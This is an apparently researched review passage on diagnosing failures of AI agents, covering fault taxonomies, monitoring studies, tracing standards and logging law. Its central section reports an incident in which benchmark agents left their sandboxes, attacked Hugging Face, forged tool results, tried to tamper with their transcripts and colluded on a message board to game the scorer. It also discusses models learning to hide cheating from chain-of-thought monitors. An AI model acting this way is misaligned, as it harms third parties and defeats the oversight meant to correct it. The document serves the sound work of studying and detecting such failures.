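In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined bug reports from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They chose projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) and at least 30 reported issues. From these projects, they collected closed issues and merged pull requests (accepted code changes), which usually document both a problem and its repair.

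Keyword searches and simple exclusions left 19,947 items. In a sample of 68, about a third were unrelated to faults, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to filter the whole set, which reduced it to 13,602. On the sample, GPT-4.1 recognised 97% of the real faults but classified only 83% of all items correctly. At these rates, nearly one in five of the 13,602 items would not be faults.

Two of the researchers read a random sample of 385 items and built a taxonomy of 34 fault types in 14 categories. The published counts add up to 370:

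| Part of the system | Faults | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48), lifecycle and state of the agent (38) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Use of files, databases and other resources (21), access to outside services (19) |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72), handling of failures (47) |

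The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in the external software that projects depend on (21.9%). Some faults were in what this report calls structural state. In the Letta project, for example, different steps built the agent's state record with different fields, and later components crashed when they looked for a missing field.

Most of these faults are in the code around the language model. Of the 352 symptoms the researchers counted, 60 were errors in building or installing the software, which occur before an agent runs. Only 24 (6.8%) were anomalies in an agent's behaviour, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role. *MAESTRO*, by contrast, classed three quarters of the failures in its test runs as silent. The two figures are compatible because people are more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong answer.

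### From symptoms back to causes

Shah and colleagues labelled each fault with a type, a symptom and a root cause, and then searched for labels that often occur together. They used Apriori, an algorithm that shops use to find products that customers buy together. For a rule X → Y, it computes two numbers:

support = share of all faults that have both X and Y

confidence = share of the faults with X that also have Y

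The researchers kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.30. The strongest rule from a symptom to a cause links installation errors to changed dependencies, which were the cause in 26 of 28 cases (93%). "State management complexity" was the cause in 12 of 24 cases of anomalous agent behaviour. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The rules that link fault types to symptoms are less useful for diagnosis, because they run in the wrong direction. A diagnoser sees the symptom and wants to know the fault. The counts in the paper allow a calculation in both directions:

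| Fault type | Symptom | Faults of this type that show the symptom | Cases of the symptom that come from this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display fault in the user interface | User interface error | 10 of 13 (77%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Faulty exception handling | Unhandled exception | 18 of 27 (67%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Structured data error | Data or validation error | 28 of 46 (61%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
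| Error in executing an agent's step | Runtime error | 11 of 26 (42%) | 11 of 68 (16%) |
| Error in calling the language model | Runtime error | 10 of 28 (36%) | 10 of 68 (15%) |

A developer who suspects the language model call when a runtime error occurs would be correct about 15% of the time, not 36%.

Some of the rules are also nearly true by definition, such as the one linking "exception handling failure" with "unhandled exceptions". The same two people assigned all three labels from the same report. Shah and colleagues describe the rules as patterns of how failures propagate through a system, but they state that the rules show co-occurrence and do not establish causes.

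### What the practitioners confirmed and what the reports omit

The researchers then asked 145 practitioners to rate the relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5. They invited leading contributors to the 40 projects by email and recruited others on Discord and Reddit. Just under half of the respondents had worked with agents for at least a year. The average rating was 3.97, and a majority gave a 4 or 5 to 33 of the 34 types, all except display faults in the user interface. In their comments, 122 respondents indicated that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience.

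The ratings support the list of fault types, but not the proportions or the rules. Respondents rated execution monitoring faults among the most relevant, yet only 5 faults in the sample were of that type. Logging faults may be rare but still matter a great deal to people who need the logs.

Respondents also pointed out gaps. One wrote that many failures in practice are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong. Others mentioned poor coordination between agents (which MAST covers), workflows that wait forever for human approval, and agents that keep calling services after they have solved the task.

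These gaps follow from where the data came from. The study excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, which makes sense in a study of repairs. But this removes what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, and an agent that samples its actions at random is likely to have many of them. The study also covers only Python projects on GitHub, and only 37 of its 385 items came from finished applications, with the other 348 from frameworks, libraries and tools.

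The keyboard purchase would probably never have entered such a collection. The framework that ran the agents worked as intended, so its maintainers had nothing to fix. The company would have updated its own copy of the price list, and the only record of the fault would have been an invoice and perhaps an internal email.

### A workflow too broken to test

Monitoring does not depend on anyone filing a report. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, a workshop paper from June 2026, applies it to a system that its developers had not yet fully connected. The system processes documents for an audit procedure that looks for debts a company has failed to record. It had two known defects:

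- It identified the type of each document but did not pass this on, so the next stage read every document as if it were an invoice.
- The stage that should compare documents with one another received no other documents to compare.

The researchers generated 120 bundles of ten documents each for fictional manufacturers. They left 20 bundles clean and put one error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence, in each of the other 100. The errors came in five types and four levels of difficulty. The researchers also ran a clean version of each of those 100 bundles, for 220 runs in total. Eight monitors based on rules or statistics then examined the records of each run. Some looked for problems within a run, some compared runs, and one checked whether the system had processed every required document.

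The variation in the monitors' findings did not separate runs with errors from clean ones, although the researchers had expected it to. They concluded that the structural defects masked the errors in the documents, and that error detection is not feasible until the structure has been diagnosed.

It may be more accurate to say that the system never produced a signal than that the signal was "masked", which suggests it was present but hidden. The comparing stage had nothing to compare, and the monitors checked things like missing fields and processing times, which a wrong invoice total need not affect. A program that recalculated the totals from the documents could have found some of the errors without any repair to the system. The researchers had used separate programs to confirm that each planted error was in place, though those programs were given the locations to check.

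The claim about the order of work therefore holds for monitors that rely on records from a stage that isn't working, but other kinds of error detection may not have to wait. According to the paper, masking should be only partial when a defect affects some inputs and not others, for example when a system cuts off long documents but reads short ones correctly.

### Where 97% of the findings went

The same study sorted the monitors' findings by severity. Marginal ones went to automatic tracking and critical ones to people:

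| What the monitors reported | Findings | Severity | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted fields with no basis in the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Other anomalies within a run | 79 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual differences between runs | 74 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual differences between runs | 23 | Critical | Human investigation |
| Documents missing from processing | 220 | Critical | Human investigation |

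The paper's headline figure for the work people are spared is 97%, the share of all findings that fall within runs (10,136 findings). Almost all of these come from a single rule that reported the same defect about 46 times in every run, so the percentage mainly reflects that repetition. A simple program that merged identical reports would have achieved much the same reduction.

The 220 reports of missing documents were false. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so it expected 20 documents per bundle when there were 10. A footnote in the paper acknowledges this. Without these reports, 23 findings remain for people to investigate.

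The severity levels also misrouted the most important defect. Reading every document as an invoice was a real fault that affected every run, but the rule that exposed it had a marginal severity rating, so its findings went to automatic tracking while the false reports went to people. An operator who followed this routing would have investigated the simulator's hidden files first.

The paper also proposes using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to tell kinds of defect apart without knowing which runs contain errors. The rule about extracted fields produced an average of 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a coefficient of 0.02. Such a constant count suggests a defect that is always present. The monitors that compare runs had a coefficient of 1.25, but they averaged only 0.44 findings per run, and independent events at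 that rate would have a coefficient of about 1.5 by chance alone. Their high coefficient therefore reflects how rare the findings were and is little evidence of what caused them.

All 220 runs come from one system, so they are strong evidence about that system but only a single case when judging others. The paper proposes three stages of maturity, in which monitoring moves from structural defects to errors in the output and then to long-term reliability, but it tested only the first. The study did not repair the two defects and run the same 220 bundles again, which would have shown whether the planted errors then became visible.

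### The records of the Hugging Face incident

An incident investigation examines one event in much greater depth. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, when agents left their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote a 37-page account and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent one. The independent account is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

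METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. The copy of the board had 1.2 million entries. Many were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

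The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it favoured agents that did something suspicious. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first batch, chosen because the agent had interacted with the board. These showed what agents on the board did when they were not attacking anything.

To test how complete the records were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so they put the share of activity they could read at a bit over 90%. In the terms of Han's diagnostic contracts, these estimates are a measured statement of where the records are complete, which most trace collections lack.

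Some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made a tool call show a result that did not come from the displayed command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler ones, and their search missed some falsified calls that they knew about from other evidence. Han's guarantee about missing records does not cover false ones.

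There is a similar doubt about the copy of the message board, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained the access needed to alter the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they consider significant changes unlikely.

### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. These agents often directed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but METR concedes that they had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

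The report lists mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to a private code repository under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

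GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they do not claim they would have detected a lie. Having a different model do the analysis would have reduced this risk.

The estimates also depended heavily on the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The number of messages on the board is much more certain, because it hardly depends on interpreting what an agent meant.

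### How the investigators inferred a motive

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks cannot be solved as intended, because the specified vulnerability cannot be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score and used the message board to collaborate on this.

METR's report concludes that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers. This conclusion rests largely on what agents wrote in their reasoning when they joined. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, which shares the report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources.

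The agents' conduct fits this explanation. Before the attack, much of the work on the board was about ways to deceive the scorer, and many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test programs, and it appeared to lose interest when they found none.

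OpenAI describes the aim differently. According to its technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, and acted to solve those tasks. In July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The accounts overlap, since information about the scorer can also help agents pass the test, but they suggest different fixes. Better protection of the answers would address theft but would do little to stop agents that face an impossible task from seeking information about how it will be graded.

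Neither account tests its explanation by experiment. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not re-run an agent with an altered history, the test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for.

A useful test would have been to correct the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a program to check their transcripts for cheating, and they put much of their effort into getting past it. OpenAI's version had no such check. If agents that knew this had submitted their forged answers and stopped, the false belief would count as a cause of the attack.

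The scope of the inquiry limits what the case can explain. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's response. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR had already published close equivalents of six of them, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators received no payment apart from the credits. They disclose that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

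### Alerts without a diagnosis

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms well before the attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
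| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led to unauthorised changes in an internal service | They took the service offline and made repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems | They began an investigation |
| 20 July | A probable link to the attack on Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face and began containment |

On 27 June the responders detected the problem and located its source, identifying the evaluation and the message board during their investigation. They could not explain what the communication between agents could lead to. On 5 July they found and repaired a more serious problem, but the incident leaders still did not recognise how important the messages were. The new evaluations started with the old board erased, and agents built another one within about a day.

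These alerts stand out more in hindsight than they did to the responders, who saw them among other alerts. When real incidents are rare, most alarms are false. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might still not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later and found a different way out.

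The attack was discovered on 19 July, eight days after it began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In another case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August, at least 44 days later. A diagnosis that begins this late has to rely on whatever records have survived.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

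Much of the case that the scorer motivated the agents rests on their chains of thought, the text that a model writes before it acts. This text can help detect misconduct. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how simple monitoring of chains of thought exposed models that cheated in METR's evaluations. The reasoning showed that the models recognised that cheating went against what users wanted. Their actions alone might not have shown whether they had misunderstood the task.

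It is harder to establish that the written reason produced the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to questions. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

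The researchers can identify omissions in the experiment because they know what they added. The experiment shows that the text not mentioning a reason is weak evidence that the reason played no part. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but some may have had that aim without mentioning it. Omissions are less of a problem for the finding that many agents wrote about the scorer.

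The experiment is weaker evidence about the reasons that a model does give. Short questions with hints also differ from a task that runs for days, in which an agent has to write down intermediate results to make progress. An agent can hardly plan an elaborate test of the scorer without mentioning it, so the written reasoning about such a plan is probably more complete than the reasoning behind a single multiple-choice answer.

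Training can change how much a chain of thought reveals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning expressed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to cheat without stating the intention. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and METR suggests this may be why the agents in the incident worked hard to falsify their tool results but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. If so, their reasoning deserves more weight than the parts of the transcript they were trying to manipulate. The reasoning of newer models may not deserve the same weight, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

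The number of agents that gave the same reason is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of them were copies of one model and they read one another's messages. When an agent joined the attack after reading that the attack would reveal how the scorer worked, its reasoning may have repeated the message. Seven hundred such statements are therefore not independent observations, just as the repeated detections in VIGIL's evaluation were not independent tests.

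An investigator can give more weight to a stated reason if it predicts something the agent does later. An agent that wants answers would search for its own task and stop once it has a solution, while an agent that wants to understand the scorer would look for records of graded runs even if it already has an answer. Many of the agents already had a forged answer and kept looking. This supports the explanation that they wanted to understand the scorer, without relying on what they said, but it does not show which agents would not have joined the attack if they had known how OpenAI scored the test.

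## What a deployment must record and report before a diagnosis can be trusted

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could estimate how complete their records were because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. An operator has to choose what to keep before knowing which run will fail, and may leave that choice to the tracing software's default settings.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

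OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and their attributes, so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a model call, which produces either a response or a request to run a tool. Other operations in the conventions include `execute_tool` for running a tool and `invoke_agent` for calling an agent.

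Each attribute has a requirement level. For an agent invocation, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets these levels:

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Name of the operation, model provider |
| Required under a condition | Type of error, if there was one; name, identifier and version of the agent; identifiers of the conversation and the data source; requested model; random seed, if the request contains one |
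| Recommended | Temperature and other sampling settings, model that responded, token counts, reason the model stopped |
| Opt-in | Messages that the model received |

The software also omits the system instructions unless someone turns on the setting that records them. With that setting off, a trace of the keyboard purchase could show that the checker ran without an error, which model it used and how many tokens it read, but not whether the text the model received included the instruction to compare prices. In the TraceElephant experiment, the diagnoser found fewer of the decisive steps without such inputs.

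None of the required or recommended attributes for an agent invocation records the version of shared data in use or the position in a random-number stream. The data source identifier could name the price list, but it need not distinguish the old copy from the current one. The seed attribute covers only the model request, and according to its description, requests with the same seed are "more likely", not certain, to return the same result. Developers can add their own attributes for these details, but other vendors' tools will not be able to interpret them.

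The conventions are also still changing. Those for generative AI now have their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release.

These conventions changed in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises existing software based on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old format by default, so two components of one agent system may use different names for the same attribute. A diagnoser that looks for only one name could mistake a renamed attribute for a missing record.

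### A proposed format for diagnoses

The conventions describe operations but not conclusions about them. Pei (2026), in *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution*, proposes a common format for both. The document is an Internet-Draft of July 2026, which means that its author submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. It divides the work among five roles:

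- Event producers record what agents, models, tools and memory systems do.
- A collector stores these records and links those that belong together.
- A detector compares an unfinished run with a baseline and reports anomalies.
- An attribution engine gathers evidence, reconstructs how the fault spread and writes a diagnosis.
- An operator or automated controller decides whether to continue, retry, change course or stop.

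One program can have several of these roles, but Pei keeps the detector's report separate from the diagnosis, because the most unusual event in a run need not be its cause. The diagnosis record for the keyboard purchase might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible actor | The price tool |
| Root-cause event | The tool's response of €28 at step 2 |
| Terminal event | The order at step 5 |
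| Failure chain | Step 2 as root cause, step 3 as propagation, step 5 as terminal event |
| Evidence | Identifiers of the events that support the diagnosis |
| Method | Name of the diagnosing program |
| Contributing actors (optional) | The checker |

Pei defines the root cause as the earliest decisive event that introduced the defect, and treats a checker that misses a detectable defect as a possible contributing factor. The draft is therefore closer to the correction rule than to the inevitability rule, which would make the checker's step decisive.

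Every identifier in the evidence field must refer to an event in the original run, but in this example nothing in that run shows that the price was really €34. The investigator learned that from the invoice. Unless someone adds the invoice to the session as a later event, the investigator can cite the response of €28 in the record but not the reason for thinking it wrong.

The diagnosis record also has no value for "undetermined". It must name a responsible actor and a root-cause event, although a separate record for rule checks allows the result "unknown". A diagnoser that should abstain can either name a suspect with low confidence or write no diagnosis. If it writes none, a later reader can't tell whether it found the evidence insufficient or never examined the run. Adding an explicit abstention that names the missing evidence would fix this.

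Other details of the draft need work. For example, including the failure chain is recommended in the text but mandatory in the formal schema. Pei has not yet claimed an interoperable implementation.

Anyone can submit an individual draft like Pei's, and the IETF has neither endorsed it nor made it a standard. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and according to its front matter, others should cite it only as work in progress. *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, 2026) is another draft on agent telemetry, submitted in the same month, so it is unclear which format, if any, will become common.

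### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by its provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

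These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Logs that meet these duties may not be enough to support a diagnosis. Article 12 states what the logs are for, but it lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification. It does not explicitly require the full input of each model call, the version of shared data or the state needed for a replay. A log of times, tool calls and errors might reveal a risk without showing which component caused it. The keyboard agent would probably fall outside these duties, because the Act does not list buying office equipment as a high-risk use. If they did apply, a six-month retention period would keep the log until the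 invoice arrived.

### Why a record is missing

When a log contains no sign of an event, the diagnoser needs to know why. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) distinguish several possible reasons that investigators easily confuse. They work mainly at the Advanced Photon Source, a US X-ray facility. Their advice is about agents that investigate faults in computers and networks, and they do not measure its effect.

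The distinction carries over to investigations of agents. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the checker opened the supplier's page:

| State of the evidence | In the purchase | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Usable evidence | The log shows a request for the page | The checker opened the page |
| Completed search, no matching finding | The log covers all of the checker's requests and contains none for the page | The checker did not open the page |
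| No instrument | The harness does not record page requests | Unknown |
| No access | Another company holds the log and will not release it | Unknown |
| Failed collection | The logging program crashed during step 4 | Unknown |

As in Han's diagnostic contracts, a missing record counts as evidence of absence only if the search was complete. If it is unknown whether a request was made, the operator would have to add logging, obtain permission or repair the logging program, depending on the cause. A diagnosis that reports only "no request found" leaves out that cause, so the operator may blame the checker when the logger crashed.

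Du and colleagues add that a successful tool call does not show that the tool obtained the information the agent needed. An investigating agent might load the supplier's page without an error and receive an empty price field. Monitoring therefore has to check both that the logging program is still running and that records are arriving.

Du and colleagues warn against treating a recent event and an older snapshot as simultaneous. For example, an investigator who sees €34 on the supplier's page a month after the order can't conclude that this was the price on the day of the order. For information that agents share, they recommend recording when an event happened, when the system recorded it, the period for which a claim holds and which version each update was based on. If the price tool's list had included a period of validity, the trace could have shown at step 2 that €28 was out of date.

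### Scoring a diagnosis together with its evidence

A diagnoser can name the right fault without citing any evidence for it. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, therefore score the conclusion and its evidence together. Their program diagnoses only security events. It determines whether an agent did something a policy forbids and, if so, which safeguard should have stopped it.

Someone writes the policy before the run. An adapter for each agent system translates its records into a common format, and fixed rules then produce the diagnosis without a language model. Ying and colleagues call the result "replayable" because anyone with the same records, adapter version and policy can recompute it without re-running the agent.

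In one test, a user asks Goose, an open-source agent, to write a short marker text to a protected file. The diagnostic program uses a shared call identifier to match the attempted write with its result, and reports that the agent carried out a forbidden action. The report must cite the request, the attempt and the completed write. If the result were missing, the program could report only an attempt. The text in the file is identical to the marker text in the request, but no record shows that the agent copied it from there, so the program leaves that link unverified.

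The main test used 24 cases from each of five agent systems. Two annotators determined the correct diagnoses without seeing the program's output. They disagreed on 17.5% of the cases originally collected, and a third annotator resolved those disagreements.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded joint diagnosis | Cases in which the action, its status and arguments, the verdict under the policy and the mandatory evidence are all correct | 0.858 (103 of 120) |
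| Joint diagnosis accuracy | The same, without the requirement for evidence | 0.908 (109 of 120) |
| Required-evidence coverage | Share of the mandatory evidence that the program supplied | 0.966 |
| Unsupported-claim rate | Share of the program's claims that lacked the necessary support | 0.036 |
| Grounded joint diagnosis on the worst system | The first measure, for TaskWeaver only | 0.792 (19 of 24) |

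In six cases, the conclusion was correct but the evidence was not. A benchmark that scored only the conclusion would have counted them as successes. The 96.6% is higher than the 85.8% because it counts individual items of evidence rather than whole cases, and one missing item makes a whole case fail. For the same reason, an unsupported-claim rate of 3.6% does not mean that 96.4% of the diagnoses were sound.

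The worst system's result matters most to its users. Its 79.2% comes from only 24 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 91%. Even the overall result has an interval from 78.5% to 91.0%, so the true rate could be slightly below the researchers' minimum of 80%.

A language model given the same records and required to fill in the same fields scored 0.683, or 21 fewer correct cases. Checking each claim against its evidence accounts for part of the difference in reliability. When Ying and colleagues removed this check from their program, the unsupported-claim rate rose by 8.6 percentage points.

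Identifying the safeguard that should have stopped a forbidden action is closer to finding a cause than reconstructing the action is. On the 30 cases where this question arose, the program's F1 score, averaged over the types of safeguard, was 0.833, with an interval from 0.690 to 0.927. The paper does not separately report how often the program abstained or how often it was right to do so. An operator would need both figures before relying on its abstentions.

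Even with such a score, the program could miss the fault in the keyboard purchase. If the policy allowed the agent to place orders, the program could correctly report an authorised action and cite complete evidence for it, although the price was wrong. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a replayable diagnosis may be wrong, and that their program cannot detect events outside the recorded boundary. Their results also apply only to particular versions of five systems. The language model in Han's experiments became less consistent on records from an outside system, so a deployment should repeat such measurements on its own runs.

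### What fuller records cost

Tracing short runs takes little storage. AgentTriage added a median of 30 to 113 kilobytes per run, depending on the agent system, so 10,000 runs would need at most about 1.1 gigabytes. Each diagnosis took about 6 to 12 milliseconds. Ying and colleagues compared pairs of runs with and without tracing and found no clear effect on total running time. They kept only the 63 of 76 pairs in which both runs behaved equivalently, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether tracing can change what an agent does.

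Complete inputs can take up far more space in long runs, because the harness sends much of the history again with every call. If each step adds one page and the harness drops nothing, the inputs of n calls contain n(n + 1)/2 pages in total:

| Steps | Pages of new text | Pages if the log stores every input in full |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 |
| 300 | 300 | 45,150 |

Storing each page once and listing which pages went into each call avoids most of this. The list also has to show what the harness shortened or dropped. Otherwise, an investigator might reconstruct an input that includes the instruction to compare prices, even though the checker never received that instruction.

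Operators can also save space by keeping only some runs. Pei advises against relying on a choice made at the start of a run, before anyone can tell which runs will fail. The draft recommends deciding later and keeping runs with anomalies, broken rules or failures. This works poorly for silent failures such as the purchase, which ends with a confirmation number and no alarm. The rule could delete its trace weeks before the invoice arrives. An operator could avoid this by keeping every trace for as long as it usually takes to discover a failure, and a random sample for longer.

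Recording also takes engineering work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial time. The project is testing whether agents can write much of this code, with engineers reviewing the plan and the result. The five adapters for AgentTriage range from 409 to 1,167 lines of code. Three of the five systems supply identifiers that link a tool call to its result. The adapters for the other two have to create these identifiers, so a mistake in an adapter could match a call with the wrong result.

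Privacy problems are harder to solve with more storage or programming. The inputs that help most with diagnosis can contain personal data, business secrets and passwords. Pei would require logging software to support removing sensitive fields or replacing them with references to protected storage, and recommends limiting access by purpose and time. A reference can include a hash, a short code computed from the content, which lets an investigator check that the content has not changed. But a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Someone who knows that a field contains a price below €100 can compute the hashes of all 10,000 possible prices in cents and find the match.

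The best way to protect passwords is to keep them out of the model's input. Du and colleagues recommend leaving credentials in the tool or service that needs them. If secrets do reach the log, how the operator removes them affects what a diagnoser can find. In the AppWorld audit, two reconstructions of a run differed in whether an old login token still worked. Replacing each token with its own consistent label, rather than using the same word for all of them, would let a diagnoser see which token the agent used without revealing the token.

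More records also give an agent more ways to mislead a diagnoser. Pei warns that an agent or tool could hide a failure, blame another component or insert instructions aimed at a diagnosing model. The draft therefore marks evidence as observed, self-reported or derived. These marks help only if the software that assigns them is outside the agent's control. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents made it appear that the displayed commands had produced tool results that actually came from elsewhere. A logger that relied on the display would have marked those results as observed.

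A complete record does not make a hosted model's outputs repeatable. In the AgentTriage experiments, only two of the five agent systems passed a seed to the model, and the other three offered no equivalent guarantee. An operator who keeps the inputs, outputs, settings and model version can still recompute a diagnosis from the record. Testing a proposed cause also requires new continuations and a replay certificate, which the operator has to collect while the provider still offers that version of the model.
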